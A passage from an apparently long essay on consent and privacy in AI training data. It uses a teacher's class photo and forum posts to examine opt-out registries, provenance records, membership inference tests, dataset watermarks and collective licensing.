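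A majority can vote for a system that leaves the group worse off overall. Suppose a new system would save each of sixty staff £10 and cost each of the other twenty £100. It would win the vote by sixty to twenty and leave the staff £1,400 worse off in total. Sixty people's indifference would then expose Helen, as Tom's does in the market. Viljoen lists special concern for some minority interests among the questions that democratic governance has to answer. Democratic decisions probably need some limits that a majority can't remove.

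Fairfield and Engel (2015), in *Privacy as a Public Good*, are more hopeful that groups can protect privacy without much help from the state. A public good, such as clean air, benefits people whether or not they helped produce it, so each person is tempted to leave the effort to others. Privacy is partly like this, and so is the shared obscurity that Selinger and Hartzog want to protect. In laboratory experiments, people contribute to public goods much more than standard economic theory predicts, and they contribute even more when they can talk to each other, when someone frames the choice as a shared one, or when they can punish those who don't contribute.

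Helen's school could try this by asking the families not to post the class photo. Suppose each of the 28 families keeps the promise with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that nobody posts the photo is

0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.24.

Even if nearly every family agreed not to post a photo, it would probably end up online, because one post is enough to put a face on the web. Cooperation works better where small lapses do little damage. Air stays clean despite one bonfire, for example, and if most of a small community stays out of a database, too few people may be left in it to train a useful model. Cooperation also requires people to discuss the matter, and a group the size of Facebook cannot meet to do so.

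### What still depends on Helen

Individual consent can still matter even when refusing protects little. Consent is sufficient if it makes a use permissible by itself, and necessary if the use would be wrong without it. The externality arguments show that consent is often insufficient. For example, Tom's agreement does not justify what the platform learns about Helen. But these arguments do not show that a company may use someone's own face or voice without asking.

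Identifying or imitating a particular person requires data from or about that person, while many predictions about groups do not. A voice generator needs a recording of Helen to sound like her, and recognition software needs a picture of her to search for her. Even in the Golden State Killer case, DNA from DeAngelo's cousins gave the police only a lead. The police also had the killer's DNA from the crime scenes, and before the arrest they checked that it matched DNA from DeAngelo's car door and a tissue he had discarded.

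But other people can supply Helen's signal, as the pupil's father did, so her refusal has to bind whoever wants to run the search or build the clone. A rule that applies only when someone first collects the data would miss him entirely. Nor would a ban on searching for her face stop every attempt to name her. If software named several of the pupils in the class photo, a stranger could work out the school and find its geography teacher on the staff page without ever measuring her face. The refusal protects her better against cloning, because her colleagues' voices can't stand in for hers. (An identical twin's might.)

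One person's refusal can prevent some predictions but not others. Wang and Kosinski's program would need Helen's photo as well as other people's profiles to guess her sexual orientation, so a rule against running such programs on her face without her consent would protect her. Her refusal would not stop a platform from using Tom's answers to predict whether she will resign, because that prediction doesn't require any data from her.

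Helen's colleagues therefore have a fair claim to take part in some decisions but not others. All eighty staff could reasonably vote on whether the school should use their records to predict who will leave, with some protection for those who would lose most. But they could not vote to clone Helen's voice for the school's phone line if she had said no.

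## Do opt-out registries work for faces, voices and writing?

Helen's refusal can bind a company she has never dealt with only if the company can find out about it. She can't write to every collector, and most of them don't know who she is. An opt-out registry is one shared list of people or works that data users leave out, because a law requires it or because they have promised to. The registry has to record her refusal, let a company match it to the data it holds, make the company act on the match, and deal with copies the company made before she refused.

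### Do Not Call

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened the National Do Not Call Registry in 2003. Anyone can add a phone number for free, and telemarketers must remove listed numbers from their call lists at least every 31 days. By September 2025 the registry held 258.5 million numbers, according to the FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). California had 28.9 million of them, or 74 for every 100 residents, though some people list several numbers.

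The Do Not Call Registry works mainly because people register the phone number itself, which a caller needs to reach them. A number is either listed or not, so callers can match it exactly. Old copies of a number hardly matter unless a telemarketer dials it, and then the phone rings, so the person knows about the violation and can report it. One agency, the FTC, is responsible for punishing offenders. Since 2003 it has sued 570 companies and 449 people and collected nearly $400 million.

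The US Do Not Call Registry does much less to stop callers who already break the law. Americans made 2.6 million complaints in the 2025 financial year, about 60% of them about recorded calls. Companies need written permission to make recorded sales calls to any number, listed or not, so these callers are ignoring an opt-in rule. Some also fake the number that appears on the phone. Still, complaints have fallen by nearly half since 2021.

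### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that added a signal to every request the browser sent, indicating that the user did not want to be tracked from site to site. Two researchers built a prototype in 2009, and the main browsers had the setting by the end of 2012, according to PPC Land's *Explaining DNT*. Sites did not have to match users against a registry, because each request carried the refusal. But no law made sites honour it, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which was writing the standard, never settled what counted as tracking. The W3C abandoned the work in 2019, and its final note, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), gives insufficient use as the reason. Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in 2025.

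A dispute over the default setting did much to undermine Do Not Track, a browser signal asking websites not to track the user. The W3C's draft standard required browser makers to leave the signal off until the user chose it, so that it would reflect a deliberate choice. In 2012 Microsoft turned it on in the quick set-up for Windows 8. Roy Fielding, an editor of the standard, then changed Apache, a widely used web server program, to ignore the signal from Microsoft's new browser. His change was disabled a month later, but neither default worked well, because sites could say that hardly anybody cared if few people turned the signal on, and that nobody had chosen it if it was already on.

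Its successor, Global Privacy Control, sends almost the same signal, but five US states require companies to honour it. From January 2027 California will also require browsers to offer it. The state enforces other opt-outs too. In October 2026 the ride company Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million to settle claims that its app gave people no way to stop the sale of their data, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026).

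### Half a million Californians

California has also applied something like the Do Not Call model to data brokers, which collect and sell information about people they have no dealings with. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send one deletion request to every registered broker through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). Brokers began processing the requests on 1 August and must collect new ones at least every 45 days, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*.

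More than 550,000 people had signed up by early October, according to the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state agency that runs the platform. For 99% of them, at least one broker had deleted their data, and for 70%, a hundred or more brokers had. That is a good result for filling in one form, but the sign-ups amount to only about 1.4% of Californians. This is a tiny share compared with the Do Not Call figure, even allowing for the 22 years that people have had to list their phones.

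The first fines were small, and mostly for failing to register on time. CalPrivacy fined the advertising broker Cybba $52,400 in August (CalPrivacy, 2026) and announced a $36,400 fine for another broker, SalesIntel, in September (CalPrivacy, 2026). Larger fines may follow, because a broker now risks $200 per unprocessed request per day, according to *DROP Is Now Live*, a guide by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. A broker that held records on all 550,000 people who had requested deletion, and deleted none, could owe $110 million a day.

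DROP works well for names and numbers. Users enter their email addresses and phone numbers, and can add codes that identify their phones and cars. The platform turns each entry into a scrambled code called a hash. Brokers scramble their own records the same way and look for identical codes, so they learn only about the entries that match. A name alone may not be enough to identify someone, because too many people share it.

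Opt-out registries mostly don't work for faces. Users don't submit a photo, so a broker holding only faces and web links would have no way to match them to its records. Brokers may also keep publicly available information, and scrapers usually defend themselves by saying their data is public. California law does not count a biometric template as public if a company took it without the person's knowledge, but the photo itself may well qualify. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) reminds brokers that they must still tell the state each year whether they collect biometric data and whether they have shared data with developers of generative AI.

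### Telling crawlers to stay out

The most widely used opt-out from AI training is for website owners. Since 1994 they have been able to post a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, should leave alone. Many now use it to turn away AI companies' crawlers by name. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind three large training sets. In a single year, restrictions had come to cover about 5% of all the text in one of them, and more than 28% of its most important, regularly maintained sources. The growth in restrictions has since slowed, according to research summarised in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026).

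Small sites rarely opt out of AI training, and when they do, the owner often didn't make the choice. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. The share that refused AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, over 70% of these refusals came from templates that online shop platforms and other providers write for their customers. When a provider's template refused training by default, 60% to 95% of its sites refused, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch the refusal on.

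Lawenda calls this delegated consent. AI companies can then argue, as sites once did about Do Not Track, that a Czech shopkeeper's "no" may only reflect how the platform set up her shop. But shopkeepers who say nothing on other platforms didn't make a decision either, so neither figure is a good measure of what site owners want.

Crawlers' compliance is easier to check, since each visit leaves an entry in the server's log. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied 40 days of logs from 36 websites at Duke University, their institution, in which 130 bots identified themselves. On one busy site they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. Bots obeyed less as the rules got stricter. AI crawlers as a group complied more than search engines' crawlers, but the ones that gather pages for AI search rarely opened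 robots.txt.

An earlier, much smaller test produced results more favorable to AI companies. Of the seven AI crawlers that visited the test site, six came from companies that had promised to respect robots.txt, and all six did. The seventh ignored the file, but its operator, TikTok's owner ByteDance, had made no such promise. Both results can be true because companies with a reputation to lose seem to keep explicit promises about their named crawlers, while plenty of other software copies the same pages. Kim and colleagues also found signs of bots using other bots' names.

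Opt-outs have some legal force in Europe. EU copyright rules let anyone mine publicly accessible works for data unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable way, and the AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to respect those opt-outs. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards, set up a group to agree on a common vocabulary, so that a site could refuse AI training while still allowing search engines. The group's drafts define how to express a preference but leave it to the law whether anyone must comply.

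None of this helps Helen with the class photo. The social media company writes the robots.txt file that covers the father's page, and the copyright probably belongs to the photographer or the school. She could ask the owner of the teachers' forum to block AI crawlers, but he would be deciding for every member. Changing robots.txt also doesn't affect existing copies. CommonPool's images came from old copies of the web, so blocking a crawler in 2026 removes none of them.

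### Lists of pictures and lists of users

Spawning, a company co-founded by two musicians, tried to give individuals their own opt-out list. In 2022 it launched Have I Been Trained, a website where people could search LAION-5B for their pictures and mark them as refused. Stability AI promised not to train the third version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on marked pictures. By March 2023 the list covered 80 million images. Most came from ArtStation and Shutterstock, which submitted their users' work in bulk, so here too a few companies made most of the choices.

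The list recorded web addresses, and *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) describes how a popular picture may sit at hundreds of them, each needing its own opt-out. The opt-outs work only if each AI company honours the list, and they do not affect models already trained. They are also all or nothing, so an illustrator cannot allow some uses of her drawings while refusing copies of her style.

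Meta's objection form for Facebook and Instagram users in Europe avoids the matching problem almost entirely, because someone who objects is logged in and Meta knows which posts are hers. This makes the form close to an ideal registry for a user's own posts and comments. It does much less for people in other users' photos, because Meta would have to recognise them to leave them out. Perhaps few of the users who don't object want their data used for AI training. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 German users, commissioned by the privacy group noyb, which opposed the training, only 7% said they wanted Meta to use their data for AI.

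### Enrolling in order to refuse

To leave a person's face out of a dataset, a company has to know what that person looks like. One artist found her medical photos in LAION-5B by uploading a picture of herself to the search tool Have I Been Trained. An opt-out that doesn't list web addresses has to match faces in the same way, so a face registry would have to store a template for each person who opts out.

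Clearview's 2022 settlement with the ACLU gave Illinois residents an opt-out form. Those who upload a photo have their faces blocked from Clearview's search results. To maintain the block, Clearview has to keep a template of each person's face, or its next crawl would put them back in the results. Clearview also had to spend $50,000 advertising the form, less than half a cent per state resident.

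PimEyes, a public face search engine, asks people who want to opt out for a photo and a copy of an identity document with the private details covered. Each photo produces one template, which can miss pictures from other angles or years, so a person may have to send several. California's regulator treats a smaller demand as unlawful. In August 2026 it fined the broker LocateSmarter $116,490, partly because it required the last four digits of people's Social Security numbers before they could opt out. CalPrivacy (2026) said this could deter people from opting out. LocateSmarter didn't need those digits, but a face search company does need a person's face to process their opt-out.

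Hashing can't protect the template as it protects a phone number in DROP. Hashes match only when the inputs are identical, and two photos of Helen give slightly different templates. Cryptographers have ways to compare templates without revealing them, but these are slower and harder to run, and the company still learns which faces matched. It also has to compute a template for every face in its collection, including those of people who never registered. A developer training an image generator may have had no other reason to measure anyone's face, and in Illinois it would risk breaking BIPA by doing so to honor opt-outs.

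False matches get worse as the registry grows. Suppose a million people register, and the software has a false match rate of one in a million. Each face in the dataset then matches one registered stranger on average, and the chance that it matches at least one is

1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%.

If a registry held one million faces and the software wrongly matched one in a million pairs of different people, a developer would wrongly remove nearly two-thirds of the people who had not registered. At a false match rate of one in a billion, that share falls to 0.1%, but the software misses more of the people who did register, especially in small or badly lit pictures. If the registry were as long as the Do Not Call list, even the stricter threshold would wrongly remove about 23% of faces.

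Voice recognition is less accurate than face recognition, so voice registries have to be short. In 2024 ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, introduced a list of "no-go voices" that blocks clones of candidates in some major elections. This works for a handful of politicians, but with a false-match rate of 1% and a million listed voices, each customer's sample would wrongly match about 10,000 of them. It is much easier to ask the customer to read a sentence aloud and check that the live voice matches the recording to be cloned. This needs one comparison and no list, and it protects people who have never heard of the company. An opt-in rule is therefore technically simpler than an opt-out registry for voice clones.

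A gait registry would need people to walk past a camera, and their templates would become much less reliable within months. Writing is harder still, because style isn't a stable identifier that a developer can look up. Zhang and Zhang's software rarely named the right author in an open search, so a developer who ran something like it on every web page would miss most registered writers and wrongly discard the work of many others. Helen could register her username, oxbow_lake, instead, but if the registry checked that it was hers, it would hold the link between her and the account that she uses a false name to hide.

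Since October 2025, YouTube has offered some video makers a tool for finding fakes of themselves. They send an identity document and a short video of their face, and YouTube shows them videos that seem to imitate it. Many of them presumably find this exchange fair, since their faces are already all over the site and the fakes cost them money. But it doesn't suit someone who only wants to keep companies from having a template of her face.

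### What a registry protects

Even a registry with good matching protects few people if few sign up. Suppose that 5% of people register, 60% of developers check the list and the software finds a registered person 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, though 5% is well above DROP's current share. The proportion of people whom a given developer leaves out is

0.05 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 2.7%.

A person who registers has a 0.60 × 0.90, or 54%, chance of being left out by each developer. If five developers act independently, the chance that all five leave her out is 0.54⁵, or about 5%. This may be tolerable for model training, but in face search, one company that doesn't check the registry is enough to make her findable.

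Now turn the list round, so that 5% of people register a yes and developers who check it use nobody else.

| | Opt-out list | Opt-in list |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all people a given developer leaves out | 2.7% | 57% |
| Chance of being left out, for someone who refuses and knows about the list | 54% | 60% |
| Chance of being left out, for someone who refuses but has never heard of it | 0% | 60% |

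Opt-in barely helps the people who would have registered anyway. Their remaining risk comes almost entirely from the 40% of developers who check nothing, and better enforcement would do more for them than a change of default. The gain from opt-in goes nearly all to people who say nothing. Matching errors also change direction. Under an opt-out list, a missed match exposes someone who refused, while under an opt-in list it leaves out someone who agreed, which is a much smaller wrong. (A false match does the opposite, so an opt-in list of faces would still need a strict threshold.)

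### Does silence mean that people don't mind?

Defenders of opt-out registries make three good points. Registries are cheap, since a line in a file costs nothing and brokers' fees pay for DROP, whereas pictures collected with consent are expensive. They leave most material available for uses that nearly everyone values, such as search engines, speech recognition for rare accents and research on the web. People also differ in how much they mind, and an opt-out lets those who care most protect themselves without making everyone else fill in forms.

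Whether an opt-out list is better than an opt-in list depends partly on what people who never register would say if asked. If 30 people in 100 would refuse but only 5 of them ever register, a developer who checks the opt-out list still uses the other 25 people's data against their wishes. With an opt-in list, if 5 people volunteer, the developer loses 65 who wouldn't have minded. For training speech recognition, I think losing the 65 is worse, because using an unwilling speaker's recordings has very little effect on her. With a face search engine, strangers can find the 25, which seems clearly worse than losing the 65.

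People tend to keep the default they are given, so it is hard to tell what their silence means. In 2003 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to become donors. When the default was to donate, 82% remained donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% chose to donate. So for organs, the opt-out rule came much closer than the opt-in rule to what people chose when they had to decide.

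App tracking seems to be the opposite case. Until 2021, iPhone apps could track people across other companies' apps unless users switched off a setting, and most had not. Apple then made apps ask, and analytics firms estimated that only about a quarter to a third of users said yes. Many people who had not opted out would therefore have refused if asked. A pop-up about advertising is different from a question about AI training, and "Ask App Not to Track" is an easy button to press. But the noyb survey is consistent with this, and no comparable evidence suggests that people would welcome a face search company if asked.

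People also have to know that there is something to refuse, which is Simmons's first condition for treating silence as consent. Telemarketing calls make this obvious, and Californians have put about three phone numbers on the do-not-call registry for every four residents. But a company can copy a class photo without the people in it noticing, so even those who would object strongly may never look for an opt-out form. The shortage of registrations for faces, voices and writing is therefore weak evidence that people don't care.

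Some of the people who care most about opting out also have the strongest reasons not to register. A woman hiding from a violent former partner has more to fear from a face search engine than almost anyone. To opt out of PimEyes, she would have to send the company a photo of her face and a copy of her identity document, then do the same for each of its competitors.

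## Can provenance tools show whose data a model was trained on?

People can't refuse a use of their data that they never hear about. They might hear about more uses if developers recorded the data's provenance, meaning where it came from, whom it concerns and on what terms others may use it. If a developer keeps no such record, or won't show it, an outsider can test the finished model for signs that it was trained on particular data.

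### What dataset builders write down

In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. Its questions include whether the people in the data knew about the collection, whether they consented, and whether they can withdraw. Sony AI could answer yes to all three for FHIBE, while the curators of CommonPool would have to answer no. But datasheets are voluntary, and many developers skip much simpler documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, a basic description of the model.

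For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), a volunteer research group of the same name traced 1,858 text datasets back to their sources and checked their licences, which set the terms on which others may use the data. Developers use these datasets to refine language models. The popular sites that host such datasets left out the licence more than 70% of the time, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong.

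Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) then extended their audit to speech and video in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*. They examined 3,916 datasets released between 1990 and 2024, often tracing a dataset through a chain of code repositories, websites and papers, and compared each dataset's licence with the terms of the sources of its content.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
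|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with no documented licence or intended use | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| Content whose dataset licence is non-commercial | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Content with a non-commercial restriction at its source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Content whose licence conflicts with its source's terms | 79% | 55% | 65% |

The restrictions on text often come from companies such as OpenAI, which forbid people to build competing models from their models' output. For speech and video, they mostly come from websites. YouTube supplied 69% of the hours of speech and 71% of the hours of video, and its terms forbid outsiders to crawl it. So a researcher can collect YouTube interviews and release them under a licence that allows any use, and a company that downloads the dataset will see that licence but not YouTube's restriction.

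Even when a dataset's records are correct, people who reuse it often drop them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced datasets into models and then into applications. Developers often dropped a dataset's copyright notice when they trained a model on it, even if its paperwork was complete, and few applications kept any credit.

Longpre and colleagues don't take a position on whether all these terms are legally binding. Even perfect licences for speech and video would have the same limit as the Creative Commons licences on Flickr, since the people recorded did not grant them.

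### Signed files

Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021 to attach the record to the file itself. The public knows its system as Content Credentials. It works in four steps:

1. A camera or editing program writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file, such as the device, the time and any edits.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and adds it to the manifest.
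3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against a certificate that shows who holds the key.
4. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed manifest that refers to the old one.

A signed provenance record reliably exposes tampering, since an altered picture no longer matches its recorded hash. The record shows who signed the original statements, but not whether they were true.

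The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file with no manifest, and many websites strip such data from uploaded pictures. A picture that has lost its credentials looks like the billions that never had any, so nobody can conclude anything from their absence. One remedy is to add a hidden watermark, which survives copying better. OpenAI pairs Content Credentials with a watermark called SynthID, which it has extended to audio, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI uses both to label what its models produce. Most of the effort behind these tools has also gone into labelling AI output, partly because EU law now requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

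A signer can also add a statement about whether others may train AI on the file. Like robots.txt, this is a request that software can ignore, but it travels with the picture and doesn't depend on the website's owner. The school photographer could have signed the class photo with either permission or a refusal. If the photographer had refused, and the social media site had kept the manifest when the pupil's father posted the photo, a scraper would have received the refusal with it.

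### What developers have disclosed

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources. For material they scraped themselves, they must list the top 10% of website domains by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. They do not have to list individual works. The EU's AI Office enforces the rule and can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check whether a developer used a particular work.

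A full list of domains would help Helen with her posts. If a crawler had copied ten million domains, its owner would have to list a million, and a busy teachers' forum might well be among them. Helen knows she posted there, so she would need little more than the forum's name. The list would help much less with the class photo, because she would learn only that the developer had copied a social network with billions of pictures.

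So far she would rarely get even that. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looks for these summaries and grades them. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five by 12 January 2026. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) lists 39 in August, when the AI Office gained its power to fine. None of the developers had named the specific websites they crawled, although the form asks for them. Most mentioned Common Crawl without giving the edition, so nobody could look up which pages it contained.

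The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades each training data summary for transparency and for usefulness, meaning whether people can find it, understand it and act on it. By December the lab had found 80 summaries, but none for 46 other models that it thinks need one.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
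| Adobe Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| Grok Voice Think Fast | xAI | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Midjourney image and video models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

The lab campaigns for disclosure and chose its own criteria, so the exact grades matter less than how widely they vary. Publicly funded and small developers got most of the top grades, which suggests that a detailed summary isn't too expensive to write. Large companies have more to lose from publishing one, since they face more lawsuits and more competitors. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, so some grades may improve.

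California's law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026 and requires less. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, developers must post a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets and whether the data include personal information, but they don't have to say whose. In its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI lists broad categories such as publicly available data and writes that some of its data "may include personal information". The law firm Goodwin (2026) noted in January that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had named a specific dataset. Almost any collection copied from the web contains personal information, so confirming that a dataset contains some doesn't tell people whether theirs is included.

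Elon Musk's company xAI argues that requiring even this much disclosure is unconstitutional, because the state is forcing it to speak and to give away trade secrets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and that an appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not ruled ten days later. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, took California's side, arguing that accurate facts about products help people choose between them (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The trade secret argument would be stronger against the European form, with its list of domains, than against summaries as vague as OpenAI's.

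### Testing a finished model

If a developer doesn't disclose its training data, people have to look in the model itself for evidence that their data was used. When narrators sued Apple, it could respond that they had shown only that their recordings were online. Membership inference, the usual attempt to show more, tests whether a model behaves as if it had seen a particular item during training.

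A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Training raises the probabilities of the words in the training texts, so a text's words tend to get slightly higher probabilities if the model was trained on it. But some texts, such as weather forecasts, are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them. The strongest tests correct for this by training many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checking which group the model being tested resembles.

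These tests work well on small models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran one of the strongest on language models with up to a billion parameters, using reference models trained on web text. The test did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that the test scores a random item the model was trained on higher than a random one it wasn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

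A test with an AUC of 0.7 can still miss most seen items when few false positives are allowed. If the scores of seen and unseen items form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.7 puts the curves about 0.74 standard deviations apart. A tester who accepts wrongly flagging 1% of unseen items will then catch only about 6% of the seen ones. Today's leading models are far larger and learn from far more text, so each item probably leaves a fainter trace. No outsider can afford to train reference copies of these models.

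Pooling many items should help. If Helen has written 300 posts, the test would flag about 17 if the model had trained on them and about 3 if it hadn't, which is a clear difference. But this works only if the tester knows that the false alarm rate really is 1%, and measuring it requires posts that are just like Helen's except that the model never saw them. Posts written after the model's training aren't suitable, because they may mention something new, such as an exam syllabus, that the model would predict poorly for reasons unrelated to membership. In a 2024 paper, Jie Zhang and colleagues argued that this problem is general and that membership inference attacks "cannot prove" a model was trained on your data, because measuring the false alarm rate for a large model would require a version trained without that data, which nobody has.

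Companies usually show users only a model's text, not its probabilities, which makes it even harder to tell whose data the model was trained on. Earlier tests that used text alone barely worked on data from a model's main training, according to *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025). The paper introduced a better text-only test that did about as well as tests that use probabilities, but those are weak too.

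A long passage that a model reproduces word for word is much better evidence that the passage was in its training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, some with people's names and phone numbers, but most people's posts will never come out this way.

A system's ability to recognize someone's face or imitate their voice doesn't prove that it was trained on their data, because recognition software and speech generators also work on people they never trained on. A good imitation of a narrator, for example, is poor evidence that the company trained on her audiobooks.

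### Marks planted in advance

Someone who prepares a text before publishing it can calculate the chance of wrongly concluding that a model was trained on it. She generates 1,000 random codes, includes one in the published text and keeps the other 999 secret. If a model was never trained on her text, the chance that it assigns the published code a higher probability than all the others is one in 1,000. She doesn't need a second model to calculate this.

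Random codes used to mark data look like rubbish, which developers filter out, so researchers have looked for marks that resemble ordinary writing. In *Perturb Your Data* (2025), the owner publishes one rewording of a text, keeps others private, and later tests whether the model prefers the published one. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a way to rewrite a whole dataset using a secret key. A language model fine-tuned on the rewritten text picks up traces of the pattern, which the owner can detect by prompting the model and analysing its replies. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) adds a mathematical limit on how often the test will wrongly flag a developer who didn't use the data. The method worked on four models and three datasets, and the signal could survive light editing of the text.

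These last two methods look for data used in fine-tuning, when a developer refines a model on a fairly small dataset. It is much harder to make a mark work in pre-training, the first and largest stage, because one website is a tiny part of the data. For that stage, *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes hiding invented facts in web pages where visitors can't see them. The owner of Helen's forum could invent a geographer, describe her career on many pages and later ask a chatbot where she was born. Invented facts got past filters, and models memorised them from few copies. The researchers tested the idea on small models and by continuing the training of larger ones, since training a large model from scratch costs too much. Search engines and web archives, which most site owners want as visitors, also read hidden text, although the researchers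 say the false facts harm only unauthorised scrapers.

Planted marks are the most promising detection method, but they have to be in place before anyone copies the data. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of similar tools for pictures, notes that people whose data already circulates may have no chance to mark it. They have to rely on statistical tests, which can confuse misuse with duplicates and similar pictures from elsewhere. Detecting a mark planted in the forum would show that a developer had used the forum, but not whether the developer had kept Helen's posts.

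### The people in the picture

Records and marks usually lead to whoever made or posted a file. In Helen's day, that was seldom the person it exposed.

| File | Likely name on the record | People it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Class photo | Photographer, or the pupil's father | Helen and 28 pupils |
| Video on the bus | The boy's account | His friend, Helen and other passengers |
| Doorbell clip | Camera maker or neighbour | Everyone who walks past |
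| Forum post | oxbow_lake | Helen |

Adding the missing names would make things worse. Someone would have to identify everyone in the picture, probably with face recognition, and twenty-nine names, most of them children's, would then be attached to every copy of the photo. For the same reason, nobody should add Helen's real name to the record of her forum post.

A record can describe consent without naming anyone. The school could attach a note saying that the photo shows twenty-nine people who agreed to its use in the newsletter and on the website, with a random code that only the school can connect to the signed forms. A developer would then know that it had no permission to train on the picture, and a parent who changed her mind could ask the school to withdraw it. This requires someone who, like the school, knows the people and has asked them, which is true of dataset builders who recruit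 volunteers but not of the boy on the bus.

A file can carry a refusal, but each new camera Helen passes makes a new file that doesn't include hers. If the camera signs its footage, the record will certify the place and time, which makes the clip better evidence of where she was. For gait in particular, Content Credentials could help camera operators more than the people they record.

### What records can still do

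Good records would make claims of consent checkable. Suppose a developer says that everyone in its speech dataset signed a form. An auditor could draw 300 recordings at random and ask for the forms. If more than 1% of the recordings had no valid form, the chance of finding no problem in the sample would be below

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

Such checks find real problems, like the faulty forms that Sony AI discovered while building FHIBE.

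Records also make deletion possible. SISA, which retrains only the part of a model that learned from someone's data, depends on knowing which part that was. When Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, nobody had a list of the models trained on it, so nobody could ask their owners to stop using them. Payment schemes need similar records to divide the money.

Shifting the burden of proof might be the most valuable change. The person who complains must show that a developer used her data, but the developer holds nearly all the evidence. A law could instead let a court presume the use if there are reasonable signs of it and the developer can't produce records showing otherwise. In December 2025 French senators introduced a bill along these lines for cultural works. Developers can fairly object that it is hard to prove a negative, and that small companies with poor records would suffer most. But a company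 can search its own training files far more easily than a stranger can test its model, and keeping records would be its best defence under such a rule.

This would help Carol Marin, the broadcaster who sued over voiceprints, because a developer can search for her programmes by title or web address. It would do little for Helen, who can't say which file she is in, because the GDPR does not require a company to identify people just to answer their requests.

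## Could collective licensing replace individual permission?

Songwriters had a version of Helen's problem long before web scraping. A café band could play a song without its writer knowing, and no writer could visit every café to ask for money. In 1847 the French songwriter Ernest Bourget heard musicians at a Paris café playing his work and refused to pay for his drinks because the café wasn't paying for his songs. The courts sided with him, and in 1851 he helped found SACEM, the first modern collecting society. Under collective licensing, such a society grants permission and collects payment on behalf of many rights holders. A society for faces, voices and writing might let people refuse or charge for uses they could not track individually.

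### From mandate to payment

A songwriter first gives a collecting society a mandate, the legal authority to license her songs. The society then sets a tariff. For example, PRS for Music's *Digital music services licence commercial terms* require on-demand streaming services to pay 16% of the relevant revenue or a minimum fee per stream, whichever is greater. Each service reports what it played, and the society deducts its costs and divides the rest of the money according to those reports.

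Collective licensing reduces the number of contracts needed. If 10,000 songwriters each dealt with 1,000 radio stations, they would need ten million contracts. Through a collecting society they need 11,000, one for each songwriter and each station.

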